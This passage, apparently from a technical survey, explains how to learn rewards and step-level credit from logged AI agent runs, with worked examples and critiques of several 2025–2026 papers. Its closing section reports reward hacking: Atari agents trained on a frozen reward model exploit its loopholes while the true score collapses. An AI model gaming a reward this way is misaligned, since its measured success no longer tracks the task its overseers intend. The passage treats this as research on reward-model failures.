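A preference is useful when people can see that one run is better but would struggle to score either. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists several weaknesses of model judges that compare runs, including favouring the longer run, overlooking a call to a tool that does not exist and missing a wrong value passed to a real tool. The order of presentation can also change a judge's verdict, and asking in both orders exposes the cases where it does. When Subramanian swapped the order of pairs of text answers, one small judge changed 38.6% of its verdicts, while the strongest of the fast judges in the study changed between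 7.7% and 12.9%.

Human labellers disagree as well, about 25% of the time in studies cited by Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025). Their paper, *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, flipped some of the labels in preference datasets for simulated robots and measured how well agents trained on the result performed. With up to 20% of labels wrong, some existing methods lost as much as 73% of their performance on particular datasets. The paper's own method scores a run by its similarity to the whole set of preferred runs instead of fitting each pair. Its performance held steady with up to 20% of labels wrong, but every method got worse at 40%.

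### Corrections, retries and ratings

Users label some runs without being asked. A correction is the most informative of these labels, because it shows what the user wanted at a particular point. A retry is ambiguous, since the user may be unhappy with the result or want something else. A rating covers the whole run and doesn't include a reason.

All of these come only from people who chose to respond. Suppose that at the refund desk 30% of the 197 customers with a wrong outcome leave a rating, but only 5% of the 803 with a correct one do. The desk receives about 59 ratings from the first group and 40 from the second, so about 60% of the ratings concern failures, although only 20% of cases failed. A developer who counts silence as approval will also mislabel cases, because 138 of the 901 customers who left no rating had a wrong outcome and will be marked as successes.

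The failures that users report also differ from the ones they don't. A customer who gets too little money will probably complain, but one who gets too much probably won't. A reward model trained on complaints could therefore learn that overpaying is safe, and collecting more of the same feedback will not correct this. A reviewer can estimate the size of the problem by labelling a random sample of the cases that drew no complaint.

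### Grading failed runs

Pass/fail labels don't distinguish an agent that handled a refund correctly until it mistyped the amount from one that opened the wrong account at the start. Suppose the records hold ten runs of one task and two succeeded. The ten runs form 45 pairs, but the labels rank only the 16 pairs that contain one success and one failure, leaving the 28 pairs of failures unranked. If all ten runs failed, the labels rank no pairs.

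One remedy is partial credit. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), from Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a tool-calling agent whose training included a checklist for each task. A language model decides which items a run satisfied, and the run's process score is the share it met. The score affects failed runs only, since a successful run has already met every item. Each run's training signal is

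$$A_i=A_i^{\text{outcome}}+0.5\,\mathbf{1}[\text{run } i \text{ failed}]\,A_i^{\text{process}},$$

where $A_i^{\text{outcome}}$ compares the run's pass/fail result with those of other runs of the same task, and $A_i^{\text{process}}$ compares its process score with those of the other failures.

For example, one run might succeed while three fail after meeting 75%, 50% and 25% of the checklist. If each comparison subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, each failure gets a signal of −0.58 without partial credit. With partial credit at a weight of 0.5, the three failures get about +0.03, −0.58 and −1.19. Training then discourages the worst failure most, but this weight is large enough that training also very slightly encourages the best failure.

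The laboratory's results don't show how much the checklist helped. The agent's score on tau2-bench rose from 32.5 to 82.5, but this followed both fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning. Also, the starting model's official score was 81.2, far above the 32.5 that the laboratory measured.

Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Success and Failure*, grade failures by where they went wrong. Their method compares a failed run, screenshot by screenshot, with the shortest successful run of the same task. The run diverges at the first step where the similarity of the two screens falls below a threshold. If a failed run has $L$ steps and matches the successful one for the first $d$, its error count is

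$$E=L-d+1.$$

A 12-step run that matches for nine steps has an error count of 4, and one that matches for only two has a count of 11. Training suppresses the second run more strongly. Among successful runs, the method favours shorter ones.

On 222 OSWorld tasks, an agent trained this way succeeded 50.0% of the time, compared with 47.3% for the same underlying method without these refinements, a difference of about six tasks. Gu and colleagues also chose the best version of each agent by its test performance, and they did not test the grading of failures separately from the preference for short successes. The result is therefore only weak evidence that grading failures helps.

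Both methods can grade stored runs, although both experiments used new runs for training. A checklist needs a judge, whose errors affect the grades. Grading by divergence needs no judge, but it requires a recorded success on the same task and assumes that a good run resembles it. The OSWorld agent that typed commands instead of clicking would have diverged almost immediately. A developer can also rewrite a failed run's task to match what the agent achieved.

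### Choosing which pairs to label

A thousand runs form 499,500 pairs, so a small labelling budget covers only a tiny fraction of them. A common approach is to train several reward models on the labels collected so far and ask about the pairs on which they disagree most. In *OPRIDE*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that this wastes questions. Suppose two actions lead to a dead end and their immediate rewards are very uncertain. The reward models will disagree about them, but the answer is useless because a good agent would take neither.

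OPRIDE therefore looks for disagreement about value. It trains several reward models on resampled versions of the labels and uses the fixed records to learn a value function for each. It then picks the pair of run segments $\tau_1,\tau_2$ for which two of the value functions, $V_i$ and $V_j$, give the largest

$$\Big|\big(V_i(\tau_1)-V_j(\tau_1)\big)-\big(V_i(\tau_2)-V_j(\tau_2)\big)\Big|.$$

After each answer, it retrains the models and chooses again. An invented example with three runs shows how the rule works.

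| Run | Value under $V_1$ | Value under $V_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.5 |

For A and B, the rule gives $|0.4-(-0.4)|=0.8$. Run A is better by 0.5 under $V_1$, and run B is better by 0.3 under $V_2$, so either answer will count against one of the functions. For A and C, the rule gives only 0.1. The two functions assign quite different values to each of these runs but nearly the same difference between them, and a comparison can reveal only that difference.

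Yang and colleagues tested OPRIDE on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Each task had 1,000 recorded runs, 950 of them by an agent that acted at random most of the time. With ten comparisons per task, agents trained on OPRIDE's rewards averaged 65.3 over ten tasks, against 57.0 for the best competing method. On AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot navigates a maze, OPRIDE averaged 56.8 and the best competing method averaged 52.8.

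OPRIDE also lowers the discount factor where its value estimates disagree, a form of pessimism, so these totals don't reflect the choice of questions alone. Another test, on seven Meta-World tasks, used that adjustment in every version and varied only the choice of questions. The average score was 58.1 with random questions, 56.8 with questions chosen by reward disagreement, and 83.5 with OPRIDE's questions. Most of the gain came from two tasks. On one, inserting a peg, the score rose from 9.7 with reward disagreement to 79.0 with OPRIDE's questions.

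Ten comparisons were not always enough. On a hammering task, the score rose from 50.3 with 10 comparisons to 75.9 with 20 and 79.1 with 30, then barely changed up to 100. On a task of pushing a coffee cup, however, it rose only from 56.7 with 10 to 59.5 with 100. On some tasks, the reward made little difference. An agent trained on one pushing task with a reward of zero everywhere scored 57.5, against 59.1 with OPRIDE, because the offline learning algorithm already kept close to the recorded behaviour.

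A script answered the questions in the robot tests. Yang and colleagues also recruited 15 people to compare clips from five Atari games, and OPRIDE did best in all five. But each person made 50 comparisons per game, so this didn't test how well OPRIDE learns from very few comparisons. None of the experiments involved language-model agents. Retraining after every answer is quick with small networks, but with a large reward model a developer would probably have to choose questions in batches.

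### A labelling procedure

Records should be split by task before they are paired. Ten runs of one task make 45 pairs, and a random split of those pairs would put the same runs in both the training set and the test set. Test pairs should also be sampled at random, because pairs selected by a rule like OPRIDE's are not typical of the records.

Two people should label a random sample without seeing each other's answers or any automatic label. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), a reviewer checked 90 runs with the automatic labels in view and, for 67 of them, confirmed every label in one step. Agreement on those runs was perfect, but it is weak evidence that the labels were right. *ANCHOR* (2026) used a better method. Without seeing the verdict of an automatic check, annotators judged 100 runs that had passed it, and they agreed with the check on 87. The sample should also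 include rejected runs, because accepted runs cannot show how many successes an automatic check misses.

Raw agreement can mislead when one answer is much more common. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, the reviewer found that the agent had not verified its work in 75 of 81 runs. Someone who answered "no" every time would have agreed with the reviewer 93% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The automatic detector of verification had a kappa of only 0.29.

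Labellers comparing two runs need separate options for "tie" and "cannot tell". A tie is evidence that the runs are about equally good, so training can use a target probability of 0.5, which pulls their scores together. "Cannot tell" means the evidence is missing, so the pair should go to someone with better evidence or stay out of training. Automatic judges also benefit from a "cannot tell" option. On OSWorld, *VeriCUA*'s own checker reached a verdict on 78% of runs and was right about 88.7% of those. Counting the undecided runs as failures reduced its accuracy to 79.5%.

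Finally, developers should record which agent and version produced each run, because a judge's errors can depend on the agent. On WebArena, one of the benchmarks that Lù and colleagues used, the experts found that the GPT-4o agent succeeded in 42.3% of runs and the Qwen2.5-VL agent in 33.3%. A GPT-4o judge estimated their success rates at 50.0% and 52.6%, which reversed their order. Without the agents' names, a developer could not see that the judge overestimated the success rate by about 19 points for Qwen2.5-VL but only about 8 for GPT-4o.

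## Crediting individual steps in successful and failed runs

Estimating step scores from labels on whole runs avoids the need to label every step. But it needs more runs than learning from step labels would, and the scores depend on what the logging agent usually did after each step.

### What one label per run costs

Ren and Xie calculate how many more runs it needs. In their setting, a run has $H$ steps, each with a hidden reward between 0 and 1. The learner sees one number per run, which on average equals the sum of the hidden rewards. Given $n$ runs and a coverage ratio of $C$ for the best agent, their algorithm, OPAC, finds an agent whose expected total falls short of the best agent's by at most about

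$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}},$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Bringing the shortfall down to $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about $H^4C/\varepsilon^2$ runs. Ren and Xie also prove a matching lower bound, so no other method can improve on this rate in general. When the records contain a reward for every step, the known lower bound is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. Having only one label per run thus costs an extra factor of $H$ in the number of runs, or $\sqrt{H}$ in the error. For a 20-step task, that is roughly 20 times as many runs.

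The proof of the lower bound uses a task with $H$ steps. At each step the agent chooses between two actions, one of which is better by a small amount $\Delta$, and the choice has no effect on later steps. The logging agent chooses at random. The label is either 0 or $H$, with probabilities that make its average correct. Choosing the better action at one step therefore raises the chance of the high label by only $\Delta/H$, and detecting so small a difference takes about $(H/\Delta)^2$ runs. With fewer runs, the learner is close to guessing at every step and loses a total of about $H\Delta$. Setting $\varepsilon=H\Delta$ gives $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ runs. The number is large because each step has a smaller effect on the label as runs get longer, while the label stays just as noisy. Poor coverage and randomness in the environment are not the reason, since this task has good coverage and a fully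 predictable environment.

OPAC looks for step rewards that add up to the labels, by minimising

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(Y_i-\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h(s_h^i,a_h^i)\Big)^2,$$

where $Y_i$ is the label of run $i$. At the same time, it fits a value function that is consistent with those rewards. Among the combinations that fit the records well, it favours one that rates the current agent low compared with the logging agent, which is a form of pessimism. It then shifts the agent towards actions with higher estimated values and repeats the process. The guarantee assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates.

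It also covers only the agent's total reward, not the scores of single steps. If every run contains exactly one login and one closing message, moving 0.3 of reward from the login to the message leaves every total unchanged, so the labels can't be used to tell which version is right. OPAC doesn't need that information, but a developer who wants to read the step scores does.

Learning from preferences between runs, with the Bradley–Terry loss in place of the squared error, gives the same leading rate. But the error has a constant factor that can grow exponentially with the largest possible difference in reward between two runs. If that difference is 10, the formula for the factor gives about 210. The factor can grow this fast because a judge prefers a much better run almost every time, so the judge's choices give little information about how much better it is.

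Worse cases arise when partial successes don't add up, as when a refund goes to the right customer for the wrong amount. Ren and Xie prove that if a run counts only when every step succeeds, some $H$-step tasks need on the order of $2^H$ runs. These tasks resemble a combination lock with two settings per dial. Someone trying settings at random opens the lock once in $2^H$ attempts on average, and a failed attempt looks the same whether one dial was wrong or all of them were. By their bound, a 20-step task of this kind needs at least 262,144 runs to bring the expected success rate within one-eighth of the best. The coverage ratio is still at most 2, which means that each correct action appears in at least half the runs, but the runs rarely contain all the correct actions together.

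This worst case applies to logs of long, hard tasks in which almost every run failed. A log with many successes is much more informative. When almost every run failed, labels on intermediate steps are far more useful than additional failures, because they show which steps were right and so allow each step to be learned separately.

### Estimating step values from outcomes

Suppose a refund agent checked the order, opened the wrong customer's account, then went back and refunded the right customer. The run succeeded, so it has a reward of 1 at the end and 0 before that. Suppose also that a value function fitted to other runs puts the chance of success at 0.80 at the start, 0.90 after the check and 0.50 with the wrong account open. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 1. (These figures are invented.)

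The simplest estimate of a step's value is its Monte Carlo return, the total reward from that step onwards:

$$G_t=\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}r_k.$$

Here $G_t$ is 1 for every step, including the mistake. A model trained to predict $G_t$ learns its average over similar steps in many runs. The success rates of 80% and 86% for the first action at the refund desk were Monte Carlo estimates of this kind. Such estimates don't require a value function, but they take many runs to become stable because everything that happens after a step adds noise to its score.

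Temporal-difference learning compares the value before a step with the value just after it:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

The check scores $0.90-0.80=+0.10$, opening the wrong account scores $0.50-0.90=-0.40$, and the recovery scores $1-0.50=+0.50$. The negative score identifies the mistake even though the run succeeded. The same method can credit good steps in a failed run. Suppose another agent made the same check and found the right account, which raised its chance of success to 0.95, but then mistyped the amount. The Monte Carlo return is 0 for all three steps, while the temporal differences are +0.10, +0.05 and −0.95, so the check gets the same credit as in the successful run.

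The weakness is that these scores are only as good as the value function. During training, $V$ is itself learned from targets that contain $V$, so an error at one state spreads to the states before it. Generalised advantage estimation, which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2016, offers a compromise by adding up later differences with shrinking weights:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{k\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^k\,\delta_{t+k}.$$

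With $\lambda=0$ this is the temporal difference alone. With $\lambda=1$ it is the Monte Carlo return minus the value before the step.

| Step | Value before | Monte Carlo return | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=0.5$ | $\lambda=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the order | 0.80 | 1 | +0.10 | +0.03 | +0.17 |
| Open the wrong account | 0.90 | 1 | −0.40 | −0.15 | +0.08 |
| Go back and refund correctly | 0.50 | 1 | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 |

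At $\lambda=0.95$, the mistake gets slightly positive credit because this agent recovered from it. If the value function is accurate, the mistake's average credit over many such runs is −0.40 for any $\lambda$. A higher $\lambda$ makes the credit vary more from run to run, and a lower one makes it more sensitive to errors in $V$.

All three estimates measure how well the logging agent does after a step. Implicit Q-learning aims higher, at what an agent could do by choosing the better actions on record. Zhen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents*, write out a version for language agents that trains two functions together:

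$$L_Q=\mathbb{E}\big[(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a))^2\big],$$

$$L_V=\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\tau-\mathbf 1(d<0)|\;d^2\,\big],\qquad d=Q(s,a)-V(s).$$

The parameter $\tau$ sets how lopsided the loss $L_V$ is. With $\tau=0.5$, $V$ becomes the average of the recorded actions' Q-values, and as $\tau$ approaches 1, it approaches the highest of them. Suppose that, after opening the wrong account, agents went back in half the recorded runs, with a 0.9 chance of success, and carried on in the other half, with a 0.1 chance. The average is 0.50. With $\tau=0.9$, the state's value is $0.9\times 0.9+0.1\times 0.1=0.82$, so opening the wrong account looks like a smaller setback, which is right for an agent that knows to go back. Implicit Q-learning uses only recorded actions, whereas ordinary Q-learning takes the maximum over all possible actions, including untried ones whose estimated values may be badly wrong.

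In long text records, two agents almost never reach exactly the same state, so the model may see each action in its exact context only once. It then has to generalise from similar contexts to tell a good action from a lucky one, and a high $\tau$ will favour both.

Zhen and colleagues use these values to train an agent to imitate recorded actions, weighting each action by $\exp\big((Q-V)/\beta\big)$. A smaller $\beta$ favours the best actions more strongly. On unseen tasks in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, their Mistral-7B agent scored 75.2, against 65.1 for the best earlier method. But their design also breaks each task into subtasks, gives an extra reward for finishing one, and replaces the full history with short progress notes. They report that plain imitation with this design already beat the earlier methods, so the result is not strong evidence for implicit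 Q-learning. Other methods, such as Digi-Q for device-control agents, also learn Q-values from recorded runs.

Verma, Tec and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning*. They trained the same models on the same recorded runs with Monte Carlo returns and with implicit Q-learning, and neither method was consistently better. In a game of Twenty Questions, Monte Carlo scored higher with little data (1.01 to 0.38), but implicit Q-learning scored higher with ten times as much (2.60 to 2.22). The order was reversed for the Llama-3-8B model on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where implicit Q-learning scored higher with little data (0.30 to 0.24) and Monte Carlo scored higher with more (0.38 to 0.31).

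The choice of training runs often mattered more than the choice of estimator. Verma and colleagues' method, BOOST, adds synthetic runs and learns a weight for every run based on how much it helps on a small set of held-out tasks. With little data and Monte Carlo returns, BOOST scored 3.46 on Twenty Questions, compared with 2.18 when a language model instead discarded the synthetic runs it classified as unsuccessful. Part of that gain may come from the held-out tasks, which belong to the same categories as the test tasks and which BOOST also uses to train the model. A method with the same held-out data but only two weights, one for all real runs and one for all synthetic runs, scored 2.80.

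### Scoring promise and progress

Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) use these estimates in *AgentPRM* to train a process reward model for language agents. They argue that steps in agent tasks often can't be clearly labeled right or wrong. An agent that clicks the wrong link can press the back button, and one that needs to post a comment may first have to leave the page to log in. Their model therefore scores each step by its promise, the chance of eventual success after it, and also learns its progress, the change in that chance since the previous step.

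Write $M_t$ for the model's score for step $t$ and $\hat Q_t$ for the estimate it should match. The loss has two parts:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12\big(M_t-\hat Q_t\big)^2\Big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big((M_t-M_{t-1})-(\hat Q_t-\hat Q_{t-1})\big)^2\Big].$$

The estimates $\hat Q_t$ come from generalised advantage estimation with $\lambda=0.95$, and for the last step the estimate is the run's outcome. In the refund run, ideal scores after the three steps would be 0.90, 0.50 and 1. The first part of the loss penalises errors in these scores, and the second penalises errors in the changes between them, such as the drop of 0.40 for opening the wrong account. A model that scored every step 0.1 too high would incur the first penalty at every step but not the second.

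Xi and colleagues treat the change in score as the step's advantage, which means using $Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$, the value of the previous action, in place of $V(s_t)$. This assumes the two are equal, which is true if the previous action always leads to the same next state and earns no reward on the way. A database lookup usually meets these conditions, but a question to a customer doesn't. Suppose the chance of success after asking for an order number is 0.80, because the customer is equally likely to give a helpful reply, which raises it to 0.95, or an unhelpful one, which lowers it to 0.65. If the reply is helpful and the agent then takes an average action, that action's true advantage is 0, but the change in score is +0.15, so the agent gets credit for the customer's reply.

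Xi and colleagues tested the model on WebShop; BabyAI, where an agent follows instructions in a grid world; and TextCraft, where it crafts items from ingredients. The reward models guided a search that kept eight partial runs at each step and tried eight next actions for each. These are the results for a small agent, Qwen2.5-3B, with success rates for WebShop and TextCraft and average reward for BabyAI:

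| Method | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert runs, without search | 46.0 | 67.4 | 29.8 |
| Search with a model of the final outcome | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Search with the run's outcome as every step's label | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| Search with AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

The third row is essentially the Monte Carlo return. AgentPRM's advantage over it is large on WebShop and negligible on BabyAI. Each test used only 90 to 100 tasks, so the gap on TextCraft is suggestive but not decisive. With an even smaller agent, Qwen2.5-0.5B, search with AgentPRM succeeded on 32.9% of TextCraft tasks, the same as fine-tuning on the agent's own successful runs without search. Xi and colleagues tried two ways of using the scores, and removing the progress term made results worse in both.

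Xi and colleagues also compared their temporal-difference estimates with the labelling shortcut that Zhang and colleagues tested in mathematics. They ran the shortcut with 16 restarts from each step, which took 1.9 times as many tokens on WebShop and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI, and gave slightly worse reward models. For fixed records, it matters more that temporal-difference estimates need no restarts. However, Xi and colleagues collected the training runs from the same agent that the reward model later guided, whereas old logs usually come from a different agent.

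### When the logging agent is weak

That difference can reverse the ranking of two actions. Suppose a company has to update 300 customer records, and an agent can either upload them through a bulk form or enter them manually. The logging agent often gets the form's column settings wrong. (The figures are invented.)

| First action | Success when the logging agent continues | Success when a stronger agent continues |
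|---|---|---|
| Open the bulk form | 20% | 95% |
| Enter records manually | 50% | 60% |

A reward model trained on the logging agent's outcomes scores the manual route at 0.50 and the bulk form at 0.20. Both scores are correct for the logging agent, but the stronger agent does better with the bulk form, so following them would lower its success rate from 95% to 60%. This can happen even when the log contains thousands of uses of the form.

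Whether the records can correct this depends on why the form sometimes worked. Suppose the logging agent checked the column settings in one-fifth of the cases and succeeded in 95% of those, but almost always failed when it didn't check. The log then contains a better way to continue after opening the form, which implicit Q-learning can find. With $\tau=0.9$, the value after opening the form rises from 0.20 to about 0.66. If every logged method of manual entry works equally well, the manual route stays at 0.50, so the form now ranks first. If the form's 20% success rate was due to luck, every recorded continuation has a value of 0.20 and no choice of $\tau$ will help.

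Temporal-difference estimates and AgentPRM's progress scores have the same problem, because their values also describe the logging agent. If a log mixes stronger and weaker agents, a developer can check for the problem by comparing an action's success rate between them. If the log comes from only one agent, an expert can judge whether the action itself was sound, or the developer can run the new agent repeatedly from the disputed choice. A few dozen runs of each option would usually be enough to detect a gap in success rates as large as 95% against 60%.

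### Rewriting the task to match the run

The methods described so far need outcome labels. Lyu and colleagues designed AgentBrew for logs that have none, and for tasks so hard that most runs fail. It relies on the fact that a failed run often achieves something else. Suppose the task was to refund five customers and email each one, but the agent refunded three and the email tool failed. The run failed at the original task but succeeded at refunding those three customers. AgentBrew replaces the original goal with the one achieved, an idea from a 2017 method called hindsight experience replay.

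AgentBrew first deletes the agent's written reasoning, because it may describe progress that the tool results contradict. It then gives a language model the original task, the tool calls and their results, and a list of the changes that succeeded. It instructs the model to edit the task as little as possible so that it matches what the agent completed. The model should prefer deleting unsupported parts to inventing new ones, and should drop exact counts and words such as "all" unless the results support them.

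The next stage scores each step by how much it helps a language model to predict the rewritten task. If $\hat I$ is the rewritten task and $x_t$ is the tool call at step $t$ with its result, the credit is

$$w_t=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(\hat I\mid x_0,\dots,x_t)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(\hat I\mid x_0,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a fixed language model. Suppose the rewritten task is "refund order 4417". Its negative log-probability might be 3.0 before any step, 2.2 after the agent looks up the order, 2.3 after a failed call and 0.8 after the refund goes through. The credits are then +0.8, −0.1 and +1.5. They add up to 2.2, the total information that the run provides about the task. AgentBrew sets negative credits to zero and rescales the rest so that the highest in each run is 2, which gives weights of about 1.07, 0 and 2. The agent then learns to imitate each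 recorded action in proportion to its weight.

Lyu and colleagues collected about 8,500 runs on GitHub, Notion and the database system PostgreSQL. They used one model, Qwen3-32B, to act, rewrite the tasks and compute the credits. Training with these credits raised its average accuracy on separate test tasks from 9.5% to 18.2%, compared with 10.3% for imitating all runs equally and 12.3% for imitating only the runs that a language-model judge approved. On Notion, the judge rejected nearly every run, and the agent trained on the rest solved no tasks.

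The tests were small, and the published percentages fit sets of 28, 28 and 21 tasks. If those sizes are right, AgentBrew solved 15 of the 77 tasks and the judge-filtered agent solved 9. AgentBrew's three accuracies, 21.4%, 14.2% and 23.8%, average 19.8%, not the reported 18.2%. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on the same weighted runs averaged 20.2%, slightly more than the larger model that produced the runs. The average score, which includes partial credit for unfinished tasks, is probably more reliable than accuracy. It rose from 49.0 to 58.7 with AgentBrew and was 48.4 with judge filtering.

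Lyu and colleagues also tested the two main stages separately on Notion:

| Task used in training | Credit for each step | Accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten | Information gain | 14.2% | 70.1 |
| Rewritten | Equal for all steps | 10.7% | 61.6 |
| Rewritten | The model's own rating of the step | 7.1% | 54.7 |
| Original | Information gain | 7.1% | 65.6 |

The accuracy of these versions differs by only one or two tasks at each rank, but using both stages together also gives better scores. Asking the model to rate its own steps worked less well than treating them all alike. In another test on Notion, Lyu and colleagues ranked the runs by quality and trained on more and more of them. Adding the worst quarter raised the score from 67.1 to 70.1. This suggests that poor runs contained useful steps, and that the weighting limited the harm from their other steps.

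One limitation Lyu and colleagues list is that a step can reveal a lot about a task without contributing much to it, and vice versa. Looking up order 4417 reveals much of the task's wording without completing any of the task, while granting a permission that the refund depends on may reveal almost nothing. The order of steps also matters, because the first step to reveal a fact gets the credit for it.

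A larger problem for judging conduct is that the rewritten task describes whatever the agent did. If an agent deletes the wrong customer's account, the rewritten task may be to delete that account, and the deletion will then receive the highest credit in the run. If the agent skips a required check, a rewritten task such as "refund order 4417" gives no basis for penalizing the omission. AgentBrew's credits can therefore help an agent learn how to use its tools, but they are a poor substitute for a reward that measures whether it should have taken an action.

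### Using a demonstration to find the important steps

When the labels are preferences, a single good demonstration can help divide the credit among steps. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a standard reward model trained on preferences gave almost the same reward to every step of a simulated robot's movement, although the true reward was concentrated in a few moments. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on a run's total reward, so it pushes up the reward of every step in the preferred run by the same amount, and the push weakens once the total is high enough to predict the label.

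Their method, search-based preference weighting, finds the closest match in the demonstration for each step of a compared run. If $d_t$ is the distance to that match, the step's weight is

$$w_t=\frac{e^{-d_t/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{-d_k/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is now a temperature that controls how unequal the weights are. The Bradley–Terry model then compares the weighted sums $\sum_t w_t r_t$. With $\tau=0.7$, the best setting in the experiments, three steps at distances of 0.2, 1 and 2 get 72%, 23% and 5% of the weight.

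On eight Meta-World robot-arm tasks, with one demonstration and 200 preference labels per task, the method averaged a 69% success rate, against 42% for the same reward model without weights. On the sweeping task, the rate rose from 23% to 75%. The best competing method without demonstrations, which ranks whole lists of runs, averaged 56% but outperformed the weighted method on two tasks. On the box-closing task, copying the demonstration alone succeeded 18% of the time, against 41% for the weighted preferences.

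Similarity to an expert is a questionable measure of a step's importance when a run goes badly. A disastrous step is often unlike anything in the demonstration, so it gets the least weight, even if it is the reason the run lost the comparison. If the step at distance 2 in the example used the wrong account, it gets only 5% of the blame. Steps on a sound alternative route also look unfamiliar. For language agents, distance is also hard to measure, since "refund order 4417" and "refund order 4471" are nearly identical as text but refund different orders.

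## How learned rewards fail outside the recorded behaviour

A model trained on one agent's records can score that agent's behaviour accurately but be badly wrong about other behaviour. These errors arise at three points in time.

| When | What the records lack | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| While an algorithm learns values | Next actions that it considers but nobody took | It assumes that escalating a case would go well |
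| While an agent trains on the scores | Behaviour that the model overrates | The agent writes ever more confident confirmations |
| After deployment | New tasks, tools and users | The retailer cuts the refund period from 30 days to 14 |

### Valuing actions that nobody took

Q-learning, a standard way of learning values, updates the value of a recorded action using the most promising action in the state that follows. For a recorded step with reward $r$ and next state $s'$, the target is

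$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

The records supply $r$ and $s'$. But the maximum covers every action available in $s'$, including actions that the logging agent never took there.

Suppose the agent first opens a refund case, which earns no reward, and then checks the order, refunds at once or escalates. The current estimates for those three actions are 0.80, 0.86 and 0.97. The records support the estimates for checking and refunding. Nobody ever escalated, so the estimate for escalation is an extrapolation, and the true value is only 0.60. With $\gamma=1$, the target for opening the case is 0.97. If its current estimate is 0.80 and an update moves it halfway to the target, the new estimate is 0.885, already higher than the value of the best recorded choice. (The figures are invented.)

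Further updates raise the estimate towards 0.97. In a longer task, the inflated value also enters the target for the previous step. With a discount factor of 0.99, 82% of an error remains after being passed back 20 steps. A neural network also shares parameters across similar inputs, so raising one estimate can also raise the estimate for escalation, and therefore the next target.

An agent that could practise would try escalating, see it fail in four cases out of ten, and correct its estimate. An agent limited to fixed records has no data with which to make that correction. Kumar and colleagues showed the effect in 2019 by training a simulated running robot on recorded data with an algorithm of this family. The robot's actual performance improved, then fell sharply as training continued, and larger datasets generally didn't prevent the fall.

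Implicit Q-learning and Monte Carlo returns avoid training targets that rely on value estimates for unrecorded actions. The resulting scores, like those of a reward model fitted to preferences, can still fail when someone searches for the action with the highest score.

### Why the highest score is usually too high

Choosing the action with the highest score favours overestimates, even if the model is right on average. Suppose 100 actions are equally good, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5 standard deviations, so the model overrates the top-scored action by about 0.25 on average. This overestimate grows slowly with the number of actions.

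| Equally good candidates | Average overestimate of the top-scored one |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 |

If the actions differ in quality, part of a high score is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for this case. If true quality $X$ is normally distributed and the score $\hat x$ adds an independent normal error $Z$ with mean zero, then

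$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid \hat x]=\mathbb{E}[X]+\big(\hat x-\mathbb{E}[X]\big)\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

When quality and error vary equally, on average half of a candidate's scoring lead over the mean reflects higher quality. Under these assumptions, a higher score always means higher expected quality, so searching harder still raises expected quality, though by less than it raises the score.

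A loss requires reward errors that are larger for some kinds of behaviour than for others, and uneven records produce such errors. Suppose an agent picks the action with the highest learned reward from 90 well-recorded actions, whose reward errors have a standard deviation of 0.02, and ten unrecorded ones, whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.3. If all 100 are equally good, an unrecorded action scores highest more than 99% of the time. If the ten unrecorded actions are each worse by 0.2, one of them still scores highest about 90% of the time, so picking a recorded action at random would usually be better.

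Some large errors are harmless, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a reward model whose scores all differ from the true reward by the same constant. Its ranking is still correct, so selecting for high scores does no damage, no matter how strong the selection.

### Training against a frozen reward model

Reinforcement learning searches much more widely than choosing from a list, because the agent can change its behaviour to suit the reward model. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested what happens when the reward model stays fixed. They first trained reward models and agents together on nine games, using up to 6,800 comparisons of clips lasting less than two seconds. In most experiments, a program that knew the true score made the comparisons. They kept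 adding new clips of the agent's play to the comparisons, so the reward model could adapt as the agent improved.

A new agent was then trained from scratch on a frozen copy of the reward model from the best run. It did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside a changing model, even though a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. The return predicted by the frozen model rose sharply while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found loopholes in the learned reward.

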